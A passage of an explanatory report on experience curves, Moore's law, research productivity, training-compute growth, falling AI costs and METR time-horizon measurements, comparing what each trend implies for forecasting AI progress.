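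They differ once production stops growing. Suppose cumulative production has doubled every two years and the cost has fallen by 20 percent each time. After a long period of such growth, cumulative production equals about 2.9 years of production at the current rate. If yearly production then stays constant, the next doubling takes 2.9 years, the one after that 5.8, and the third 11.5.

| Years after production stops growing | Cost if it depends on time | Cost if it depends on cumulative production |
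|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 57 | 72 |
| 10 | 33 | 62 |
| 20 | 11 | 51 |

### A test on 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared how well the two laws predicted the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each year in a series, they fitted the laws to the earlier data, forecast the later costs and measured the errors.

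Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. William Nordhaus's combination of the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. The 2017 follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also found that Wright's law did only slightly better. When one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

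The laws performed alike because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology. Nagy and colleagues confirmed that measured values of w were close to m / g. But yearly production rarely fell much in their data, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when an industry stops expanding. The evidence on AI has the same problem, since spending and computing power have grown throughout the period researchers have measured.

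Even a law that fits past data well gives forecasts with wide error ranges. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. With the expected error, the range was 3 to 12 cents for 2020 and 0.4 to 11 cents for 2030.

### The research behind each doubling of chip density

Economists disagree about whether constant research can support exponential growth. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, it can support such growth forever, and doubling the research doubles the growth rate. In Charles Jones's 1995 model, growth eventually falls to zero unless research effort keeps rising. Jones and three colleagues later used Moore's law as a test, because chip density had grown steadily for decades and they could estimate the research that produced that growth.

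Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. To count research effort, they added up the research spending of chipmakers and equipment manufacturers and adjusted it for scientists' pay, so that higher salaries wouldn't count as more work. They then used this equation:

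growth rate of density = research effort × research productivity

Transistor density grew by a steady 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 7 percent a year on average. The productivity of that research must therefore have fallen 18-fold.

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that this result depends on what counts as an idea. Productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, because chips gained far more transistors a year in 2014 than in 1971. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" Moore's law is a claim about exponential growth, so the objection matters less here than for ideas in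 general.

The count of researchers is a bigger problem. Companies such as Intel also pay for research that has nothing to do with transistors, and when Bloom and colleagues counted only research on semiconductors, the increase fell from 18-fold to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues show that further assumptions could remove it altogether:

| Assumption | Remaining increase in effort |
|---|---|
| Count only semiconductor research | 8× |
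| Half of that research is for products such as solar cells and sensors | 4× |
| The average researcher has a quarter as many ideas, because talent moved to software | none |
| Older, more bureaucratic companies make research twice as hard | effort halved |

Only the adjustment to 8-fold comes from data. Guzey and colleagues present the other adjustments as a hypothetical exercise and think it implausible that the effort needed stayed constant. The assumptions about talent and bureaucracy also don't help a company with a fixed budget, because it has to pay for slow research whether the cause is scarce ideas or bad management.

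Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that output should be measured in computing power, which is what buyers want, rather than in transistors. ("Eroom" is Moore spelled backwards, a name first used for the falling productivity of drug research.) Processor performance grew by 52 percent a year from 1984 to 2003 but only 9 percent a year from 2011 to 2014. By this measure, the research spending needed to double performance rose by about 18 percent a year, which means it doubled roughly every four years. The estimate uses unsmoothed yearly figures and leaves out GPUs, which kept getting faster.

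The same post contains evidence that the trends don't depend only on spending. Adjusted for inflation, research spending on chips levelled off around 2000 and didn't rise again until 2010, yet transistor counts kept growing. Growth in processor performance did slow soon after spending levelled off, but the end of Dennard scaling is enough to explain that.

### The rising price of a chip factory

Chipmakers also have to spend more on factories. According to *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper that compares progress in DNA sequencing and computing, the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years, a trend known as Rock's law or Moore's second law. At that rate, the cost rises about 5.7-fold in a decade.

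Factories could become this expensive without making transistors more expensive as long as density doubled every two years. If every factory processes the same area of silicon a year, one built four years later costs twice as much but makes four times as many transistors, which halves the factory cost per transistor. By the more cautious estimate, TSMC's density rose only about 1.7-fold in the six years to 2026. If Rock's law still holds, the cost of a factory rose 2.8-fold over those six years, so the factory cost per transistor went up by about two thirds.

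As a result, fewer companies can afford to compete. According to Soft Machines, four companies pursued the 10-nanometre generation, and three remained after GlobalFoundries decided not to develop the next one. Those three (Intel, Samsung and TSMC) still run the leading processes, although Rapidus is trying to join them.

### Training compute before and after 2010

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 milestone AI systems, the oldest from 1952.

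| Period and systems | Doubling time (range) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all systems | 21.3 months (17–29) | 1.5× |
| 2010–2022, ordinary systems | 5.7 months (4–9) | 4.3× |
| Late 2015–2022, largest systems | 9.9 months (8–17) | 2.3× |

Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as Moore's law, so better hardware could supply the growth without larger budgets. After that, compute grew much faster than chips improved, so developers had to buy more chips. The largest systems, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time because large companies paid for them.

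The early trend rests on only 19 systems, and Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale group by intuition before checking it with a statistical rule. Earlier studies with small samples had reached very different conclusions. A 2018 study of 15 systems found that compute doubled every 3.4 months. Another found that growth almost stopped between 2018 and 2020, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

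The latest measurement is between those extremes. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 percent interval is fourfold to sixfold a year.

### Where the fivefold growth comes from

Epoch AI attributes the growth to more chips, longer training runs and better chips. The computing power that a dollar buys has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which leaves this much for everything else:

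5 / 1.49 = 3.4

Measured in doublings, about a quarter of the growth in training compute came from better chips and about three quarters from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, enough to account for all the growth that better chips don't explain. Developers pay for each chip and for each hour it runs, so these costs cover both more chips and longer runs. Using the chips more efficiently would also raise compute, without raising the cost, but on these figures it can have added little. The figures are rough, however, and the price-performance series starts three years after the compute series.

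Chip supply shows a similar split. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, so better chips increased computing power only by a factor of about 1.2.

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) divide up the past decade's growth in the same way. They estimate that compute per dollar rose 1.5-fold a year and investment in hardware 2.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give 3.75-fold growth a year, close to the roughly fourfold growth they report for the largest training runs.

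AI developers have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But total computing capacity is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49, the yearly growth in computing power per dollar, suggests that spending on these chips rises about 1.7-fold a year.

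### How much research do better algorithms take?

Growth in algorithmic efficiency also depends on people and experiments. To calculate when AI research could speed itself up, Tadepalli used a central estimate that research staff grow 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, staff numbers rise 18-fold in 3.3 years, an increase that took chip research more than four decades. If algorithms improved at a steady rate while staff grew this fast, research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, fell 2.4-fold a year. The real fall is probably smaller, because many people outside the leading companies also find better methods, and their number may have grown more slowly.

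AI companies now use AI agents as well as hiring people. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the growth can't last long. Agents run on chips, so using them is another form of spending on compute.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Barnett of MIRI, examines how much compute researchers used to develop new methods. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in the initial training of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

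| Innovation | Compute for the published experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm, a way to rescale values inside a network, 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO, a way to divide a model's training data structures among GPUs, 2020 | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the transformer, 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

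A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and needed only a short test. For the others, compute rose 2.53-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware speed rose 2.14-fold. Since computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year in the data Barnett used, researchers must have spent more on their experiments.

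This doesn't prove that new ideas need more compute each year, because researchers with larger computers tend to run larger experiments. Barnett found that compute use rose with hardware speed. About half of the innovations would have been possible on hardware no faster than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

Barnett counted only published experiments on methods that worked, which leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, methods that companies kept secret and improvements to post-training. If the trends continued until 2028, a typical innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and, unless it needed almost no compute, 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit that would have allowed half of the past innovations would then block a much larger share of new ones.

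Finding the transformer took much less compute than benefiting from it. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed could do the 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of the original experiments in about 28 hours. But the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with training compute, so developers got most of its value by spending far more on later models.

### What would happen with constant budgets and staff?

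If developers stopped spending more on each training run, growth in training compute would slow immediately. They could use only about 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before. If chip companies also stopped increasing their research, that growth would gradually slow too.

We can estimate how gradual the slowdown in chips would be from Bloom and colleagues' figures. Between 1971 and 2014, density doubled about 21.5 times while the effort needed rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the one before:

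18^(1/21.5) = 1.14

With constant effort, each doubling would therefore take about 14 percent longer than the last. Starting from a doubling every two years, density would rise about 14-fold in a decade instead of 32-fold, and by the end a doubling would take 3.3 years. If past effort rose only 8-fold, density would rise about 17-fold. These estimates assume that doublings keep getting harder at the historical rate and that no physical limit comes first. TSMC's density has grown much more slowly than this since 2020 even though research didn't stop growing, so projections based on past productivity may be too optimistic.

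Algorithms could slow down much faster. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year. If that is because each percentage gain takes effort in proportion to the efficiency already reached, constant effort would add the same absolute amount every year:

efficiency after t years = 1 + t × ln 3

After three years, efficiency would be 4.3 times its starting level, compared with 27 times if inputs kept tripling. In the NanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, the labour needed for each gain stayed about constant. If that were true everywhere, efficiency would keep growing exponentially with constant effort, but METR doubts that it is.

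If investment in hardware alone levelled off, Genewein and colleagues expect that hardware would still become 1.5 times as cost-effective each year and algorithms three times as efficient. Together, these gains would cut the cost of running a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold drop each year, a task that now takes $1 billion of compute would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

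This calculation assumes that both rates hold without growing investment. The controlled studies of small models suggest a slower rate for training. Multiplying their 1.6-fold yearly improvement by 1.49 for hardware gives 2.4-fold a year, or a doubling about every nine and a half months. Even the 1.6-fold rate comes from years in which AI research was expanding.

### What limits spending and computing power now?

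Electricity is one limit. Today's largest AI data centres use close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, and Epoch AI estimates that one of this size takes about two years to build. The energy efficiency of Nvidia's chips has improved by about 30 percent a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year and runs don't get longer, the power that a run needs grows by a factor of:

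5 / 1.3 = 3.8

If a training run used one gigawatt today, its successor two years later would use about 15 gigawatts. Developers can reduce this by using numbers with fewer bits, training for longer or dividing the work among several sites. Epoch AI expects the current trends to continue through 2030, while Bengio and colleagues think shortages of energy or data could plausibly slow progress before then.

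The size of data centres could also slow the trend. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A 100-day run on all of Colossus 2 could use about ten times as much. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach that level around the end of 2026 and 26 times the size of Grok 4's by the middle of 2027. Meta's Hyperion could support the larger run, but it should reach that capacity only in January 2028.

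Chips are another limit, because the largest training runs have been growing twice as fast as the supply of new computing power. If both trends continue, the share of the world's AI chips that the largest run needs will double every year. If that share started at 5 percent, it would reach 100 percent in a little over four years. Developers also need chips for research and for serving customers, so growth in training compute would have to slow well before then. The rising flash prices that Keller mentioned suggest that memory may be scarce too.

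The cost of training may become a limit even if there are enough chips and electricity. If it grows 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $12 billion in two years, $150 billion in four and $525 billion in five. A developer can borrow or raise money from investors for a while, but eventually its customers have to pay for these runs.

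## Do exponential gains in chips and algorithms make AI exponentially more capable?

Whether AI's capability grows exponentially depends on how it is measured. On Epoch AI's capability scale, leading models gain about the same number of points each year, while the length of the software tasks they can complete has doubled every few months. The price of a fixed level of performance has also fallen, but recent estimates of how fast range from less than twofold to 13-fold a year.

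### Why each improvement takes more compute

The scaling law L = k·C^(-a) relates reducible error, L, to training compute, C. If a is 0.1, halving the error takes 2^(1/0.1) = 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much compute. Halving it again takes another 1,024-fold increase, for a total increase of about a million-fold.

Exponential growth in compute therefore cuts the error by a constant percentage each year, so the absolute improvement shrinks as the error does. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, the error falls by 15 percent a year and halves every 4.3 years. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, as constant budgets would allow, the error would fall by 4 percent a year and halve every 17 years.

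### Does scaling need its own Moore's law?

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) argues that developers can keep moving along this curve only if efficiency keeps doubling. Lu separates the "logical compute" in a scaling law from the energy needed to supply it:

energy = logical compute / efficiency

Logical compute is the arithmetic a model would need if it used every weight and the same precision throughout. Better chips, lower-precision numbers, mixture-of-experts designs and better software let developers get more logical compute from each joule.

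Suppose a developer has the same energy budget every year and efficiency doubles β times a year. After t years, the share of the reducible error that remains is:

(1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2))^(-κ)

The exponent κ has the same role as a, and Lu sets it to 0.063. The formula gives these results:

| Efficiency | Error left after 10 years | Error left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 86% | 83% |
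| Doubles every two years | 75% | 60% |
| Doubles every 16 months | 69% | 50% |

The error falls a little even without better efficiency because the formula adds up the compute of all the years, as if one training run never stopped. If developers trained a new model from scratch each year on the same energy budget, each model would be no better than the last without efficiency gains. Lu's conclusion depends on the budget staying constant, but so far developers have increased training compute mostly by spending more. They will need efficiency gains to replace that growth only when spending levels off.

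Lu compares the doublings to Moore's law, which worked as a "coordination device" because chip companies expected the next doubling and invested accordingly. In the interview that AI Podcast Clips transcribes, Jim Keller gave the example of a builder whose bricks halve in size every two years. Each house takes longer to finish if the builder keeps laying the same number of bricks a day, but a builder who knows that smaller bricks are coming can design machines to lay them faster.

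The comparison suits AI hardware better than algorithms. TSMC announces the dates and promised densities of its manufacturing processes years ahead, so chip designers can plan for them. AI developers publish no such schedule for training methods and keep many of them secret. Lu acknowledges that AI has no agreed pace and that the available rates aren't comparable. The 16-month doubling comes from image recognition, while a 280-fold fall in the price of using a language model over two years means the price halved about four times a year. A shared roadmap also doesn't guarantee progress, since TSMC's density has grown much more slowly since 2020 than Moore's law predicts.

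### A capability index that rises in a straight line

Epoch AI estimates that its Capabilities Index has risen about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Ho and colleagues found that leading models gained 0.55 units a year on the original scale behind the index (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Their method used only benchmark scores, with no dates or compute figures, so they didn't assume that progress was linear.

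Diminishing returns would produce such a line. In Ho and colleagues' analysis, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so fivefold growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, a year. Better methods add 0.30, for a total of 0.57. This agrees with the measured 0.55 but doesn't independently confirm it, because Ho and colleagues calculated the contribution of better methods from the gains that compute didn't explain.

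The straight line also depends on how far apart the scale places the models, which can differ between two scales even when they rank the models almost identically. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a similar scale, using ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones. Six of the ten showed signs that some models might have seen the questions in training. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it roughly halved the estimated effect of capability on price.

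An April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

### How long a task can an AI agent complete?

METR's time horizon, sometimes called a Moore's law for AI agents, is the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

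METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it calculates the horizon. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled people to try the task and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

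chance of success = σ(s × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and s determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The function σ turns the result into a probability. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the time horizon.

GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

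METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that its growth might have sped up in 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Dror Poleg gives doubling times from METR's results file, with data up to April 2026, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives one for the models of 2024 and 2025.

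| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| 2019 to April 2026 | 188 days | 3.8× |
| 2023 to April 2026 | 129 days | 7.1× |
| 2024 and 2025 | about 3.5 months | about 10× |

METR found that exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR didn't try to fit an S-curve, because growth showed no sign of slowing and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. The data therefore can't show when the doubling will stop.

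METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent often fails. Once an agent can complete nearly all the tasks, a few results on the longest ones can move the estimate by many hours. METR added the warning in May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. By September, it had not added any newer models to the page.

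The tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and a computer can score them. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The people whose times METR uses know as little about the project as a new employee would. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

The horizon can grow exponentially even though returns to compute diminish. Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step wrong with probability e, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is:

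(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1 percent per step, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 0.5 percent, it has the same chance of completing 138, so halving the error rate doubles the length of the task. But under a scaling law with a = 0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times the compute, while training compute grows only about 2.6-fold in seven months. Lower error in predicting text therefore can't explain the growth in task length by itself. Agents have probably also become better at noticing and correcting their mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for.

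Toby Ord objects that charts of the time horizon leave out the cost of the work. Over the seven years they cover, the number of weights in models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens generated per task about 100,000-fold. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with Ord that harder tasks often need more steps, and that more reinforcement learning doesn't seem to let models do more steps in each pass through the network.

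Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares the cost with that of human labour instead. It estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50 percent horizon for about 3 percent of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen. The cost per task can still rise, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them. If a person costs $100 an hour, 3 percent is $6 for a two-hour task and $48 for a 16-hour one. An employer would also have to find and redo the failed attempts, which make up half of all attempts at the 50 percent horizon.

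### How fast does a fixed capability get cheaper?

Models have become far cheaper to use. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price of a million tokens fell 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The price halved about every six months, and this understates the gain because the newer model is much better.

To account for quality, researchers can track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. An early study that did this, summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, found that the price per token fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. According to Zhu, the study's estimates of the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score.

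But cheaper tokens don't necessarily make answers cheaper, because reasoning models use many more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year.

They separated the causes by comparing all models with open ones, which any company can run, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of computing. They treated the extra fall among closed models as the effect of growing competition. After subtracting the improvement in chips, they attributed the rest to algorithms, including better training data. Applied to their published rates, this method gives:

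| Benchmark | Total yearly fall | Algorithms | Chips | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3× | 3.2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 3.3× | 1.4× | 2.5× |

The error ranges are wide, running from 5- to 26-fold for the mathematics test. The figures also cover only models that were cheaper or better than earlier ones. Across all open models, the cost of a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the improvement in chips alone would produce. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers build many models for other goals, such as speed.

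Competition can also lower prices even when the technology hasn't changed. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks in 2026.

In Epoch AI's newer study, Emberson and Roodman also count the tokens that models use. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports the study's main result, that costs have fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from GPQA Diamond, where the cost of answering one question at a fixed level of accuracy fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 in less than 18 months.

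According to the same study, the price of computing fell by a factor of 1.51 a year from 1940 to 2001. On a logarithmic scale, AI's price fell about six times as fast. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the AI data start in 2023, while the historical series cover much longer periods.

Prices fall more slowly the longer a capability has existed. Across the study's five benchmarks, prices fell by an average of 66 percent a quarter just after a model first reached a score, but by 32 percent a quarter two years later. Those rates equal about 75-fold and 5-fold drops a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up, but they didn't test this. Developers may also train models specifically for well-known benchmarks, which would make useful work look cheaper than it is.

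Zhu measures the whole market rather than its cheapest models, using this formula:

ln(price) = constant + b × capability + month effect

The month effect measures how the price of a given capability changes over time. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. All of the decline came from better models entering the market at similar prices. Half of it occurred in two months, and the price did not fall between January and July 2026.

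Zhu withdrew an earlier finding that the price per completed task had fallen. Two of the three versions of Zhu's index of that price rose and one fell, but the error ranges of all three include zero change. The data don't contradict Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices. They also use token counts from the summer of 2026 for every earlier month.

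| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | cheapest token at a fixed score | 9–900× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2024–2025 | cost of a benchmark at a fixed score | 5–10× |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2026 | cheapest answer at a fixed score | 13× |
| Zhu, 2025–2026 | average token at a fixed capability | 1.7× |
| Zhu, 2025–2026 | average completed task | not established |

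### Linear in one unit, exponential in another

The capability scale and the time horizon can describe the same progress. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts one into the other, with the horizon in minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

GPT-4's capability of 1.60 corresponds to a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 to one of about three hours. A capability gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6. Capability can therefore rise in a straight line while the horizon doubles about every four months. The formula accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

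The two descriptions use units that mean different things, though neither description is more correct. A chip with twice as many transistors has exactly twice as many switches. The capability scale has an arbitrary zero, so it can't show that one model is twice as capable as another. Hours have a natural zero, but an agent with twice the horizon doesn't necessarily produce twice as much. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could divide the problems among themselves. An agent whose horizon rises from 8 to 16 hours can do work that was previously too long for it, which may make it much more or much less than twice as valuable.

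The time horizon and the cost per completed task are the most useful measures for forecasting when AI could take over a kind of work, because an employer can compare both with a person's. For work where mistakes have serious consequences, the forecast needs a time horizon measured at a success rate above 50 percent. The price per completed task matters most for predicting how widely people will use an existing capability, but Zhu's results show that the public data on it are poor. The capability index is better for comparing models over a long period, since it combines many benchmarks.

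Uncertainty also depends on the unit, because a modest error in the slope of a straight line becomes a large error in the length of a task. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extended the trend by three years, which added three improvements the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Converted into a time horizon, the forecast for October 2028 was 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

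A forecast should also state how much the user can spend. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as matching earlier performance became cheaper. When they held the cost constant, progress on GPQA Diamond was only about half as fast. On the software and mathematics benchmarks, higher spending made much less difference. Depending on the work, a company with a fixed budget may therefore see slower progress than the record scores suggest.

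### Does every tenfold increase bring a new kind of computation?

In the interview transcribed by AI Podcast Clips, Keller made the bolder claim that every tenfold increase in computing brings a new kind of computation. He credited the idea to a friend, apparently the chip architect Raja Koduri. Early computers worked on single numbers, later ones on lists of numbers and then on matrices. Keller expected the next step to be "topological" computation, which treats a huge set of data as a shape. He saw a similar progression in AI, from hand-written rules to searching through chess moves to networks that learn patterns from images.

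If Keller is right, what computers do could change in ways that a steady line on a graph doesn't show. But he said he was guessing that the pattern would continue, and that he knew of no way to describe how the amount of computing relates to the mathematics it makes possible. He also noted that the underlying operations, such as adding, comparing and loading numbers, have hardly changed.

His examples don't establish that each tenfold increase in computing power brings a new kind of computation. Training compute growing fivefold a year increases tenfold about every 17 months, so there should have been about four new kinds between 2020 and 2026. Most leading language models in those years were still transformers, which mainly multiply matrices. Reasoning models might count as one new kind, but they use the same arithmetic.

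To test the claim, researchers would have to define in advance what counts as a new kind of computation and record how much computing power was available when each one appeared. They would also have to show that each one needed the extra computing power, by checking that the same method fails with a tenth as much, even after careful tuning. The transformer is a partial example, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with computing power. But the advantage grows smoothly, and earlier experiments by Gundlach and colleagues found it in models far smaller than today's. If new methods keep turning out to work at small scale, then researchers had lacked the ideas rather than the computing power.
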